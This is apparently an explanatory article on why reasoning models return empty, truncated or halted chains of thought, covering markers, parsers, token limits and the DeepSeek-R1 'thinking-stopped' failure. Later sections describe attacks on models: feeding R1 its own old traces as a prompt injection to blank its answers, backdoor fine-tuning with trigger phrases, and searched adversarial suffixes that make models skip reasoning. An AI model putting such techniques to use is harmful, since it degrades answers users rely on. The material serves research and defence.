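# When Reasoning Models Stop Thinking or Give No Answer: Empty, Truncated and Halted Chains of Thought

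## How a reasoning model's output is built, and where it can break off

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before its final answer. This written reasoning is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 models are familiar examples of reasoning models. On a hard problem, the trace can run to many thousands of tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes. A token is often a word or part of one.

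Usually the trace ends and an answer follows. But a trace can be empty, stop mid-sentence, or loop until the software running the model cuts it off, and a trace that looks finished can have no answer after it. This happens on both ordinary and adversarial questions, and the user often gets a blank response with no error message or refusal. Researchers have offered several explanations, which are hard to judge without knowing what the model writes and what other software does to the text before anyone reads it.

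### One stream in two phases

A language model writes one token at a time, each chosen in the light of everything before it. A reasoning model does the same. It has no separate channel for thought: the trace and the answer are stretches of a single stream, and only markers tell them apart. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, set out the usual format as a reasoning phase between two markers, with an answering phase after the second. Counting the token that closes everything, a complete output has five parts:

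1. an opening marker;
2. the reasoning trace;
3. the end-of-thinking marker, which closes the trace and opens the final answer;
4. the final answer;
5. the end-of-sequence token, by which the model ends its whole output.

The model generates the third and fifth parts, the end-of-thinking marker and the end-of-sequence token, like any other token. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. In ordinary generation, no rule requires the end-of-thinking marker to appear before the end-of-sequence token, or at all. The model learns this order in training, and it holds nearly always for some models and tasks but much less reliably for others.

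There is also no standard marker for reasoning. NVIDIA's *Reasoning Parsing*, a guide to its Dynamo serving software, lists two different pairs of markers for the Kimi models alone.

### Who writes the first tokens

A chat application holds a list of messages, whereas the model needs one unbroken sequence of tokens. The chat template does the conversion. As Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, a template can also append the tokens that start the assistant's turn, so that the model goes on to write a reply. (Hugging Face hosts open models and maintains Transformers, a widely used library for running them.)

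Templates for reasoning models often also write the opening marker. Qwen's *QwQ-32B*, the usage page for an earlier Alibaba reasoning model, says that starting the output this way prevents empty thinking, which can make the answers worse. DeepSeek gave similar advice after observing that its R1 models tended to skip the reasoning on certain queries, writing the two markers with only blank lines between them. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-R1-0528* says that a later version of the model no longer needs the forced opening.

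So developers knew about empty traces early and tried to prevent them by putting the opening marker in the template. This encourages the model to think but doesn't guarantee it, because the model can still produce the end-of-thinking marker as its next token. The opening marker is also now part of the prompt, so it may be missing from the output, which the QwQ page describes as normal. A program that looks for the marker in the output won't find it when it is missing.

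Some templates have a switch that turns reasoning on or off. Reasoning is on by default for the Qwen3 series and off for DeepSeek-V3.1 and IBM's Granite 3.2, according to *Reasoning Outputs*, part of the manual for vLLM, an open-source program that serves language models. NVIDIA warns that Kimi K2.7 may keep reasoning even when the switch is off.

Writing the opening marker for the model is a small case of prefilling, which means supplying the start of the model's output for it to continue. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a harmless use, in which a developer who wants an answer in JSON, a structured data format, writes the first characters of the object and lets the model complete it. The software removes the end-of-sequence token from the last message so that the model can continue it. A developer can prefill the reasoning field in the same way.

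The model processes prefilled tokens like any other earlier tokens in the sequence, and nothing marks them as written by someone else. Whoever controls the prefill can therefore include the end-of-thinking marker, so that the trace is already closed when the model starts generating. Koh and colleagues insert the marker partway through a trace and find that the model sometimes continues reasoning after it.

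### How an output ends

Generation stops either when the model produces the end-of-sequence token or when the output reaches its token limit and the software stops it.

The token limit covers the trace and the answer together. If the limit is *L* tokens, the trace takes *r*, the answer takes *a*, and each of the two closing markers takes one, the output is complete only if *r* + *a* + 2 ≤ *L*. The answer comes last, so an output that exceeds the limit loses some or all of its answer before it loses any of the trace. A developer who sets the limit based on the expected length of the answer alone will get many empty answers.

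Qwen's sample code for QwQ-32B allows 32,768 new tokens, while a generic snippet for the Transformers library on the same page allows 40, which would cut off almost any trace partway through. When a thinking budget runs out, the serving system can also insert the end-of-thinking marker itself and leave the model some room to answer, rather than simply cutting off the output. Koh and colleagues include such cases in their experiments.

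### How the stream becomes two fields

Most users never see the raw stream. A parser, a small program in the serving system, splits it into a reasoning field and an answer field, usually called "content". Newer models are typically still served this way. For example, Together AI, a company that hosts open models, serves DeepSeek V4 Pro with the same two fields.

The rule for splitting is simple. In vLLM's parser for DeepSeek-R1, text counts as reasoning until the end-of-thinking marker appears, and everything after the marker counts as answer. The awkward cases are the ones where the marker is absent or has nothing behind it. vLLM's parser for Qwen3 handles them as follows:

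- If the marker is absent and thinking is on, the parser takes the output to be truncated. All of the text goes into the reasoning field and the answer field is null.
- If the marker is present and nothing follows it, the answer field is null as well.
- If the marker is absent and a developer has switched thinking off, all of the text goes into the answer field.

The first two rules return the same null for two different events. Under the first rule, if the model skips the trace and gives a correct answer with no marker, the parser files that answer under reasoning and the user gets a blank. Under the third, if the model reasons despite the switch and never writes the marker, the parser delivers its reasoning as the answer.

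Other parsers fail in the opposite direction because they require the opening marker to be in the output, rather than treating text as reasoning from the first token. A user who posted *GLM 4.7-FP8 Reasoning Start Issues?* on vLLM's forum found that the model's output began without that marker, so the parser always reported null reasoning.

The division also affects software agents, because vLLM looks for tool calls (the model's requests to run a program or a search) only in the answer field. If the output ends inside the trace, no call reaches the tools, even if the model had already worked out which one to make.

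### Four kinds of trace

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, provide the clearest published scheme for sorting these outputs. They built it to measure how fine-tuning on data without reasoning can make a model lose its traces, but it applies to any output with markers. Each trace falls into one of four classes:

- **Valid**: complete, non-empty, and reliably separable from the final answer.
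- **Empty**: the markers are present with nothing between them.
- **Missing**: no reasoning trace can be found in the output.
- **Truncated**: a trace begins, but the parser cannot read it as complete.

The classes describe only structure, so a valid trace can be wrong throughout and may have played no part in producing the answer. The structural sorting seems dependable, because the three researchers labelled 100 outputs by hand and agreed with their parser on all of them.

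Their measurements before any fine-tuning show how common broken traces are in ordinary use. They tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 256 questions each from a chemistry set, a set of school mathematics problems and a set of coding tasks. On mathematics, at least 93.8% of every model's traces were valid. But on chemistry, 27.0% of traces from both Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B were truncated, as were 16.4% from Olmo-3-7B, and 42.6% of Llama-R1-8B's outputs had no trace that the parser could find. No model produced an empty trace on any set, though with samples of this size the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

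Qwen3-8B answered 28.9% of the chemistry questions correctly overall, and 39.6% of those for which it produced a valid trace. Valid traces made up 73.0% of its outputs, and 39.6% of 73.0% is 28.9%, so the truncated outputs contributed essentially no correct answers. A missing trace reduces accuracy less, because the output can still contain an answer. By the same calculation, nearly three percentage points of Llama-R1-8B's overall accuracy came from correct answers without a valid trace.

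These rates may not apply to deployed systems, because Twist and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Qwen advises against greedy decoding for QwQ-32B because it can lead to endless repetition. Some of the truncated chemistry traces might have finished under other settings.

Truncation can happen in two ways. In an early stop, the model emits the end-of-sequence token inside the trace. In a cut-off, the model is still writing when the output reaches its token limit, which Twist and colleagues call "overflow". They found that one model, after fine-tuning, mostly stopped early on mathematics and mostly hit the limit on chemistry. Raising the limit may let some of the cut-off traces finish, but it doesn't help with early stops, because the model has already ended its output.

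Two other failures have no name in this scheme, because it grades the trace and they concern the answer.

In one type of failure, the reasoning reaches a result and the trace closes, but the output ends there with an empty answer. The trace looks structurally valid, although there is no answer to separate it from. The software that Twist and colleagues released does, however, separately count how often an answer is present. In the related "thinking-stopped" failure reported in DeepSeek-R1, a trace appears but the final answer is empty.

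The other is reasoning token overflow, in which the reasoning trace has closed, at least formally, but the model continues reasoning in the field meant for the final answer. The name is confusing because "overflow" can also refer to output that exceeds its limit, whereas here the output need not be near its limit.

### Refusals and blank answers

A refusal is an output in which the model declines the request in words, with or without giving a reason. By this definition, a blank answer is not a refusal, whatever caused it. Some blanks may still have the same cause as refusals, such as safety training, but determining this requires evidence from outside the answer field.

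A null answer field is not enough to identify the cause. The model may have stopped early, been cut off, or produced a reasoning trace with nothing after it, or the parser may have put a good answer in the wrong place.

The forum thread *Qwen3.5 only output reasoning and no content* shows how easily people misread a blank answer. A user asked Qwen3.5-4B, served through vLLM, where the 2020 baseball World Series took place, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. The answer field came back null, as did a separate field for refusals. The reasoning field held a long trace in which one stadium after another was suggested and rejected. It included a remark about being stuck in a loop and broke off on the word "Wait". The user reported getting no answer whatever limit they set. A reply, apparently from the forum's automated assistant, blamed the parser and ruled out the token limit.

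That diagnosis fits the evidence poorly. If the model had written an answer that the parser failed to separate, the answer should have appeared at the end of the reasoning field, but it didn't. A cut-off explains the broken last line, and a loop explains why raising the limit never helped, since a loop can fill any limit. An early stop would look much the same, though. Serving interfaces return a finish reason, which records why generation ended and would probably have shown which explanation was right, but the user printed only the message.

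### One question, seven outputs

A single multiplication problem can show the whole range of outputs. Suppose a user asks a reasoning model for 17 × 24, which is 408. The template supplies the opening marker, the parser follows vLLM's rules for Qwen3 with thinking on, and the limit is 200 tokens. The outputs, the limit and all token counts in the table are invented for illustration.

| Output | Raw stream after the opening marker (invented token counts) | Reasoning field the user sees | Answer field the user sees |
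|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Trace (60), end-of-thinking marker (1), answer (8), end-of-sequence token (1): 70 in all | The full working | "17 × 24 = 408." |
| Empty trace | End-of-thinking marker (1), answer (8), end-of-sequence token (1): 10 in all | Nothing | "17 × 24 = 408." |
| Early stop | Part of a trace (25), end-of-sequence token (1): 26 in all | "17 × 20 = 340, and then" | Null |
| Cut-off at the limit | Trace that keeps rechecking the sum (200), no closing marker of either kind: 200 in all | Repeated checks that end mid-line | Null |
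| Full trace, no answer | Trace (60), end-of-thinking marker (1), end-of-sequence token (1): 62 in all | The full working, including 408 | Null |
| Spilled reasoning | Short trace (20), end-of-thinking marker (1), more working (45), second end-of-thinking marker (1), answer (8), end-of-sequence token (1): 76 in all | "17 × 20 = 340." | "Wait, 17 × 4 is still to add", more working, a stray marker, then "17 × 24 = 408." |
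| Refusal | Trace (30), end-of-thinking marker (1), words that decline (12), end-of-sequence token (1): 44 in all | Working that identifies the sum as an exam question | "I can't help with exam questions." |

Three of the seven outputs give the user the same null. The finish reason identifies the cut-off, because it is the only one of the three that ended at the limit. The early stop and the full trace without an answer have the same finish reason, since both end with the end-of-sequence token. The end-of-thinking marker distinguishes them, but the parser drops it when it fills the fields. A reader can guess which of the two occurred from whether the working looks finished, which is easy for 17 × 24 and much harder for a proof. An investigator needs the raw stream to be certain.

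An empty trace, by contrast, is easy to miss. In an application that shows only answers, the output looks normal, and on an easy sum the missing reasoning does no harm. On a harder question, the only sign might be a wrong answer.

### Four candidate explanations

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for these failures.

- **The marker.** The step from trace to answer depends on the end-of-thinking marker, and the output fails when that marker is absent, comes too early, or does not have its usual effect on what the model writes next.
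- **Training.** A model learns from its training data to leave the trace empty, either in general or on particular subjects.
- **Reasoning that does not converge.** Some prompts set off a trace that never settles on a result, so it runs until it reaches the limit.
- **The surrounding system.** The template, the token limit, the parser or a filter loses, cuts or withholds text, and the model itself may have worked normally.

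These explanations may apply to different failures. A trace that closes immediately and one that never closes probably have different causes, even when the user sees a blank response in both cases.

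## A missing marker: the empty answers of DeepSeek-R1

Researchers have debated the marker explanation most directly for DeepSeek-R1. A March 2025 paper reports the accidental discovery of the thinking-stopped failure, in which no answer follows the reasoning trace. An April paper attributes the failure to an end-of-thinking marker that comes too early, while a May reply argues that the marker never comes at all. All the experiments ran through programming interfaces or chat websites, which usually hide the markers, so researchers mostly had to infer whether and when a marker appeared.

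### An accident in an arithmetic study

Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, tested whether a reasoning model would notice an error planted in its working. They changed one or more digits in the results of a correct trace written by R1, then gave the altered trace to a model with the original question. R1 often accepted the false number. In one case, R1 had multiplied two large numbers correctly, but it returned the wrong figure after a single digit of the fifteen-digit product was changed.

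The study also included six word problems from GSM-Ranges, a dataset of school exercises with very large numbers. In one, Janet's ducks lay 8,488,302 eggs a day. R1 gave no final answer to some of these problems, apparently three of the six, since a timing comparison covers only three and, according to a note, the others stopped. Through the API, the answer field came back empty.

The name "thinking stopped" is a little misleading. Cui and colleagues report that the traces in these cases still contained a relatively complete solution, so R1 had done most or all of the thinking but gave no answer.

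The blanks did not depend on the changed digits. R1 also returned blanks when its whole input was a trace it had written earlier, with no digits changed and no question attached. The March paper calls the probability of a blank "very high" but gives no rate.

OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao also received the altered traces, but the paper reports the failure only for R1. The comparison is weak because the traces were R1's own reasoning. Nobody tested whether o3-mini would also give an empty answer when given its own traces.

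Plain arithmetic rarely caused the failure in these tests, so the researchers suspected something in the logic of word problems. They doubted that input length was a factor.

### Plain sums do it too

A month later, Cui, Cai and Wang (2025) found in *Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack* that plain arithmetic easily causes the failure. They collected 100 of R1's own reasoning traces on random problems, 25 for each of the four basic operations. Each trace had already caused an empty answer once when given to R1 as input.

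They needed 125 attempts to find those 100 cases, so about 80% of the traces led to an empty answer. The rate ranged from 68% for subtraction to 100% for multiplication, where all 25 attempts gave an empty answer. The overall rate is probably the most informative figure in the paper, because it comes from traces that nobody had yet selected for failing.

The main experiments reused the 100 arithmetic traces and added 25 from word problems. Cui and colleagues ran each of the 125 prompts three times, for 375 runs per condition. Since every arithmetic trace had failed once before, these runs measure how often a known failure recurs, not how often R1 would fail on a fresh trace.

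The researchers also had a language model shorten the traces to about 60% of their original length on average. The shortened subtraction traces produced blanks in 49 of 75 runs (65.33%), well above the rate for the full-length ones. For multiplication and division, however, shortening made blanks much rarer. The paper does not explain this difference.

It does take the subtraction result as support for the earlier view that length is not what triggers the failure. But its multiplication figures are hard to square with that. Four language models each shortened the multiplication traces, by different amounts:

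| Model that did the shortening | Share of the text kept | Runs with an empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| moonshot-v1-32k | 84% | 49% |
| o3-mini | 79% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48% | 33% |

The two versions that kept more of the text failed more often. Shortening seems to have removed something that contributed to the failure, but it is unclear from the figures whether that was the length itself or particular lines of the working.

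The March and April papers may conflict less than they seem to. In the March arithmetic tests, R1 received the question, an altered trace, and a line presenting the trace as its earlier thinking. In April it received only the trace. This difference in set-up could explain the new result even if the kind of mathematics that matters is the same.

It also affects how seriously to take the failure as an attack. The April paper presents it as a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts text into what an application passes to its model. The paper defines the attack as adding text to a user's ordinary prompt, but its experiments left that prompt out, on the grounds that the trace is so much longer that the result would be nearly the same. That is plausible, but the paper didn't test it. In March, R1 gave empty answers to some word problems even with the question present, so the lack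 of a question can't be the whole cause.

### What a single space changed

Cui and colleagues then used prefilling to see how the start of R1's output affects the failure. The simplest change, prefilling a single space, had the largest effect. With that prefill, R1 generally gave a normal answer when the input was an old trace.

They also moved the old trace out of the input and into the prefill, so that R1 had to continue from it. Some runs still returned nothing. The others produced little or no further reasoning, then the end-of-thinking marker and a normal answer. When the trace was in both the input and the prefill, every run on addition and subtraction failed.

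In the runs with the trace in the prefill, the marker was visible in the output. A parser would normally have removed it, so it seems that no parser was dividing the text in this mode. If so, a parser probably didn't cause the empty outputs in the same mode, and it is more likely that R1 ended its output at once. In these runs, an answer followed whenever R1 wrote the marker.

The effect of the single space is harder to interpret. The space may have changed how the host's template opened the model's turn, or led R1 to skip the reasoning phase, and the paper doesn't give the raw sequence that the model received. The effect does show that the failure depends on how the output begins, so the input alone can't explain it, but this doesn't favour one account of the marker over another.

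### Too early, or never?

The April paper offers its explanation as speculation. It has four steps:

1. An old trace in the input makes the end-of-thinking marker a likely next token, so R1 writes the marker too early.
2. R1 goes on to write its final answer.
3. The answer is mistaken for reasoning and ends up in the trace.
4. When the final answer is due, there is nothing left to write, and the answer field stays empty.

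The third step is hard to reconcile with what users saw. Under the usual parser rule, an early marker should produce a short trace and a full answer, which is nearly the opposite. The explanation works only if some further fault puts the text in the wrong field, and the paper has no independent evidence of one.

Its own measurements are also evidence against the idea that early markers caused the blanks. If they did, addition, one of the two operations with the most blanks, should have had many early markers. But with the trace in the prefill, the marker appeared least often for addition. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a blank output can't contain a marker, so more blanks will mean fewer markers under almost any explanation.

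In May 2025, two researchers, one of whom had worked on the two earlier papers, argued in a reply that R1 never writes the marker in these cases. They supported this with three tests.

When forced to produce the marker early, R1 closed the trace and carried on reasoning in the answer field, which the two researchers named reasoning token overflow. If an early marker empties the answer field, the field should have been blank.

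The May reply measures the effect with 50 questions from each of three datasets: StrategyQA (general-knowledge questions that need several steps), GSM8K (school mathematics) and AQuA (algebra). The researchers sent every question to DeepSeek's official service and to Volcano Engine, a commercial platform that also hosted R1. In the vast majority of runs, the trace closed within 50 tokens. The remaining reasoning then went into the answer field, and if the answer's length limit was low enough, the output ended before any usable result. Under the conditions most favourable to the attack, an average of 96.33% of runs failed to return the right answer, which matches 289 of 300 runs (150 questions on two hosts). The effect was somewhat weaker on AQuA, and some answers were still lost with a limit of 5,000 tokens.

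So an early marker puts too much text in the answer field, whereas the thinking-stopped failure leaves it empty. This is strong evidence against the April explanation. However, the text that forced the early marker was different from an old trace, so the test shows what an early marker does, and only indirectly that none occurred in the original failure.

When the researchers changed the limit on the answer's length, the length of the reasoning trace stayed the same. If the text in the reasoning field were a misplaced answer, lowering the limit should have shortened it.

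The test made sense at the time. According to DeepSeek's API guide of February 2025, the limit applied only to the final response, with a default of about 4,000 tokens and a maximum of about 8,000, while the trace could separately run to about 32,000. In a later version of the guide, the trace counts towards the limit, so a low limit today could cut off either the reasoning or the answer, and the test would no longer distinguish anything.

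Even in 2025 it was the weakest of the three. The April explanation assumes that an answer gets mistaken for reasoning. If the host's software made that mistake when it filled the fields, it may well have made it again when it counted tokens. The unchanged length therefore shows how the host classified the text, not necessarily what R1 was writing. The official service also didn't enforce the limit reliably. In the overflow experiment, its answers frequently exceeded 4,000 tokens, while those from Volcano Engine did not.

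The researchers had R1 continue from a trace that had stopped without an answer, and R1 added nothing. When they added the end-of-thinking marker to the end of the same trace, R1 wrote an answer.

This test is the most persuasive because it changes only one thing and the answer returns. R1 evidently had everything it needed to answer except the marker.

### Different hosts, different markers

The overflow experiment also showed that R1's official service and common unofficial deployments recognised different end-of-thinking markers. Text that closes the trace on one host may be ordinary text on another, even though both run a model under the same name.

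Any experiment that inserts a marker therefore depends on the host. If the marker has no effect, it may be the wrong one for that host. The difference also means that some of R1's behaviour around the marker comes from the deployment, including its template and tokenizer (the software that turns text into tokens), as well as from the trained model. The basic failure doesn't seem to come from one provider's faulty set-up, since the April paper tested R1 on both the official service and Volcano Engine. But the failure rate on one host may not hold on another.

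The May reply also suggests a way to detect overflow. When the marker comes early, the one R1 would normally have written often appears later, alone on a line in the answer field, where an application could look for it. The researchers also propose telling the model in advance to ignore such markers. Neither measure would help with a blank answer, which has no text to check.

### Did R1 simply end its output?

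The debate has focused on whether R1 wrote the marker early or never wrote it. R1 could also have written the marker at the normal point and then ended its output without an answer. If R1 never wrote the marker, we still need to explain why the output ended. The most obvious explanation is that R1 wrote the end-of-sequence token inside the trace, which would make the thinking-stopped failure an early stop in the terms used earlier.

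The table compares these possibilities with the evidence from the May reply.

| Finding | Early marker, answer misplaced | Marker at the normal point, then nothing | End-of-sequence token inside the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forced early marker fills the answer field | Strongly against | Slightly against | Compatible |
| A limit on the answer leaves the trace the same length | Slightly against | Compatible | Compatible |
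| R1 adds nothing to a halted trace | Compatible | Compatible | Expected |
| R1 answers once the marker is added | Unclear | Strongly against | Expected |

The result in the last row makes it unlikely that R1 had written the marker itself before ending its output. If it had, the parser would have removed the marker before anyone saw the trace, and putting it back would have returned R1 to the same position as before. R1 should then usually have ended its output again, but it wrote an answer instead.

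But the test doesn't show why the trace stopped, because adding a marker can get an answer from almost any unfinished trace. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel, Adlakha and colleagues (2025) cut R1's traces off at between 64 and 1,024 tokens to find out how much reasoning it needs for school mathematics. Where a trace was unfinished, they added a closing marker and the first words of an answer. R1 almost always supplied a number, even though these traces had stopped only because the researchers cut them off. The May test therefore shows only that the trace was still open and that R1 could have answered from it.

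A missing marker could not by itself have made R1 stop. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 4-billion-parameter Qwen models that, on some prompts, never wrote the marker and kept reasoning. Something else must also have happened to stop R1, and the token limit is an unlikely cause. A trace could run to about 32,000 tokens, and the halted traces held nearly complete solutions, with no report of the endless repetition that usually uses up the limit.

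The simplest explanation is that R1 produced an end-of-sequence token inside the trace. This would explain why the answer was empty, why R1 added nothing when it continued from the same point, and why the marker made a difference. On this account, the May researchers were right that the marker was missing, and it was missing because R1 ended the whole output where it would normally have closed the trace. Early stops are known to happen in other models, where Twist and colleagues measured them directly after fine-tuning.

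None of the three papers, however, shows the token, which the interface hid along with the markers. DeepSeek's guide of the time also said that requesting log-probabilities, which record the probabilities the model assigned to candidate tokens, would cause an error. Even a finish reason wouldn't have shown whether a marker came first. If a rule in the host's software had stopped generation for some other reason, the result could have looked the same from outside.

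These limits came from the interface. R1's weights are public, so a researcher with enough hardware could run the model directly and read the last token of a halted trace. The researcher could also block the end-of-sequence token until the marker appears. If R1 then closed the trace and answered, the early stop would be close to proven.

It would still be unclear why an old trace has this effect. The March paper suggested that the logic of word problems might be responsible. The April paper found the failure in plain sums and tentatively linked it to simpler calculations. Neither paper isolates the feature it proposes. Another possible explanation, which none of the papers tests, is that R1 rarely saw reasoning like its own in a user's message during training. An input that ends in a finished solution may resemble a complete document, which would make the end of the text a likely continuation.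 This would fit the failures in which R1's input was a bare trace, but it fits less well with the fact that R1 wrote a substantial new trace before stopping.

### Halts with nobody attacking

R1 has also stopped inside a trace when no one was trying to make it fail. To test whether it could find a single fact in a long input, Marjanović and colleagues invented 100 facts about a user and placed each one in about 120,000 tokens of unrelated documents. R1 retrieved 95 of them, but it sometimes produced incoherent text, which the researchers describe as the model being overwhelmed.

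In the one example printed, the hidden sentence was about a user whose mood depended on the strength of the WiFi. R1 began by restating the question, broke off mid-sentence, and switched to explaining in Chinese a programming pattern used in Java. It then stopped without writing an end-of-thinking marker.

This is better evidence in one respect than anything in the three papers on the thinking-stopped failure, because Marjanović and colleagues could evidently see the closing marker when it was there. They print it in other examples of R1's output. They used Together AI's interface and generally set no maximum length, so an ordinary token limit is an unlikely cause. With such a long input, the output might still have hit Together AI's own limit on total length, but the printed text ends on a complete sentence, and a limit would more often cut the text off mid-sentence.

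The same study found gibberish like that in the retrieval test after long reasoning. In 50 runs, the researchers asked R1 to state a historical fact, solve ten competition mathematics problems, and then repeat the fact. R1 skipped the first step in 30% of runs. In the others, it recalled the fact nearly 85% of the time, and some of the failures contained incoherent text. A long stretch of R1's own writing may therefore disrupt its output as a long input does. The researchers don't report how many of these outputs stopped before the trace had closed.

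The April paper says that the halts on overlong inputs closely resemble the thinking-stopped failure, and takes them as confirmation that the failure is widespread. The halts look the same from the outside, but the circumstances were quite different. The arithmetic traces that R1 received in April averaged between roughly 2,600 and 6,900 tokens, far less than 120,000. R1's new traces were coherent and nearly complete in the thinking-stopped cases, while the example from the retrieval test became incoherent in its second sentence. The halts in the retrieval test were also rare, since a run that stops with no answer would presumably count as a miss, and there were only five misses in 100.

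The comparison does support the narrower claim that R1 could end its output before closing its reasoning trace, on at least one host, without an attacker and without being shown its own reasoning. That makes an early stop a more credible explanation for the thinking-stopped failure, though the two kinds of halt may have different causes.

### One model, so far

The original results on the thinking-stopped failure concern R1 as companies served it in early 2025. DeepSeek has since released newer models and changed the interface. Nobody appears to have published a replication on a later DeepSeek model or another model family, or to have checked whether the old traces still produce empty answers.

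Similar empty answers occur with other models. In *Gemini 3.0/2.5 API returns HTTP 200 with empty content*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes intermittent responses with a normal finish reason and about 1,500 tokens, all counted as reasoning, but no answer. The user wasn't attacking the model and couldn't tell whether it had failed to write an answer or Google's software had lost one.

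## Can the end-of-thinking marker switch reasoning off?

When DeepSeek-R1 halted without answering, adding the end-of-thinking marker to its trace made it answer. The marker can evidently start an answer, but it may not stop the reasoning, which could continue in the answer field.

Experiments on other models have given mixed results. When the marker comes before any reasoning, the trace stays empty almost every time, and most models write shorter and less accurate outputs. But some models keep reasoning when researchers insert the marker partway through a trace, especially if much of the reasoning was still to come.

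### Markers before any reasoning

The best case for a switch comes from *To Think or Not to Think*, a 2025 workshop paper by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues. They expected the model to treat a pair of markers with nothing between them as a finished reasoning phase and go straight to its answer.

They placed both markers after the question and tested seven open models on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems for American school students. Four of the models were distilled versions of R1, smaller models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs. The other three were QwQ-32B, Light-R1-7B-DS and Open-R1-7B.

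The models produced no reasoning trace for 90% to 100% of the problems, depending on the model. Output length and accuracy both fell by about 80% relative to their normal levels. Zhu and colleagues call this the "unthinking vulnerability".

"Vulnerability" is a slightly odd word for this test, because the markers went into the chat template, which the operator controls and an ordinary user can't edit. The effect looks more like a control that operators could use. DeepSeek began forcing the opening marker a week after releasing R1, but the closing marker alone was then enough to produce the effect.

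For most of the models tested, asking them not to think works far less well than using the markers. A direct instruction to skip the reasoning succeeded in only 2.5% of cases on the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model and 3.4% on the 7-billion one. Showing the models examples of answers without reasoning never worked. *BoT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the project, found that a similar instruction had no effect on four models, although a fifth, Marco-o1, skipped its reasoning 56.2% of the time.

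### Getting the model to write the markers

An attacker who can't edit the template has to make the model itself produce an empty trace. Zhu and colleagues tested two ways of doing this.

In one attack, called a backdoor, the attacker fine-tunes the model so that a particular trigger phrase in the question leads to an empty trace, while other questions get normal reasoning. The other attack leaves the model unchanged and appends a string of tokens, found by automated search, that also leads to an empty trace.

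The table gives the range of results across models. MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, mostly easier than those in AIME. The losses are relative, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% counts as a 25% loss.

| Method | Models | Trace skipped, MATH-500 | Trace skipped, AIME 2024 | Accuracy lost, MATH-500 | Accuracy lost, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained-in trigger | 8 | 97.6–100% | 90.0–100% | 22.5–76.7% | 70.6–90.0% |
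| Suffix found separately for each question | 8 | 86.2–100% | 73.3–100% | 26.5–59.1% | 58.1–100% |
| Suffix found on other models | 3 | 75.2–94.2% | 73.3–83.3% | 28.9–42.3% | 62.0–88.4% |

The same suffix can work on many questions. On the four distilled R1 models, suffixes found with 10 MATH-500 problems worked on 91.6% to 98.0% of the other 490, and on 83.3% to 96.7% of the AIME problems.

Accuracy fell much more on the harder problems. With the trained-in trigger, the 7-billion-parameter distilled model dropped from 93.0% to about 67% on MATH-500 and from 56.7% to about 17% on AIME. One would expect this if the model had really stopped reasoning, because a direct answer is more likely to be right on an easy problem.

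On MATH-500, the trigger also shortened the whole output by 82% to 98%, and the suffixes shortened it by 78% to 90%. The remaining output was too short to hold the models' usual reasoning, so they can't have moved all of it into the answer field.

The trigger results are weaker evidence about the marker, though. Fine-tuning taught those models to leave the trace empty and also what to write after it, so the short answers may have come from the training. The suffix results are better evidence because the model's parameters stayed the same, but the suffix remained in the input while the model wrote its answer and may have affected more than the markers.

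Further training can weaken the effect. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest distilled model on examples whose outputs start without reasoning and then go back to reason properly. The share of skipped traces fell from 100% to 71.2% when the researchers supplied the markers, and from 100% to 76.8% with a suffix. With the trained-in trigger, it fell only to 98.2%. A model's behavior after an empty trace seems to be partly learned, and new training can change it.

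### A marker in the middle of a trace

Koh and colleagues tested the marker later, after the model had begun to reason. They were motivated by the fact that reasoning traces take a lot of compute, and a model often keeps checking long after it reaches its answer. Early-exit methods try to save tokens by closing the trace once the answer looks settled.

The experiments used two such methods. DEER prompts the model for a trial answer each time the word "Wait" appears in the trace, and exits if the model's confidence in that answer is above 0.95. DynaSoR prompts for a trial answer every 256 tokens and exits when three in a row match. When either method exited, the researchers inserted the end-of-thinking marker and let the model write its final answer. They also inserted the marker if the trace reached its own length limit first.

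They ran four models on five benchmarks with 2,087 questions in total. Four of the benchmarks cover mathematics (GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024), and the fifth, GPQA-Diamond, has graduate-level science questions.

A model that has moved on to its answer has no reason to close the trace again. A second end-of-thinking marker in the answer field therefore suggests that the reasoning had continued. The regeneration rate is the share of runs in which this happens:

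regeneration rate = (runs with another marker in the answer field ÷ all runs) × 100%

Averaged over the five benchmarks, it ranged from 1.3% to 33.9%:

| Model | DEER | DynaSoR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

The averages give each benchmark equal weight, although AIME has 30 questions and GSM8K has 1,319. This raises the figures for the less reliable models, because the failure was more common on harder benchmarks. If we count every question equally, the rate for QwQ-32B with DEER is about 19% rather than 33.9%.

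However, the denominator includes runs in which the model closed its own trace and nobody inserted a marker. Among the runs that DEER stopped early, QwQ-32B wrote a second marker in 45.6%, again averaged over benchmarks.

Model size doesn't explain the differences. The larger distilled R1 model failed much more often than the smaller one, but Qwen3-14B, which is about the same size as the larger one, rarely failed. Koh and colleagues suggest that training may also matter.

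### When the second marker appears

In every setting, the regeneration rate was zero when the model ended its own reasoning. A second marker appeared only after the researchers had inserted the first, either at an early exit or at the limit.

A second marker also appeared more often when the exit removed more of the reasoning. Koh and colleagues estimated how much was removed by comparing each shortened trace with an uninterrupted run on the same question. For R1-Distill-14B with DEER on MATH-500, a second marker was rare when the exit removed less than 20% of the reasoning, but it appeared in about 40% of runs when more than 90% was removed.

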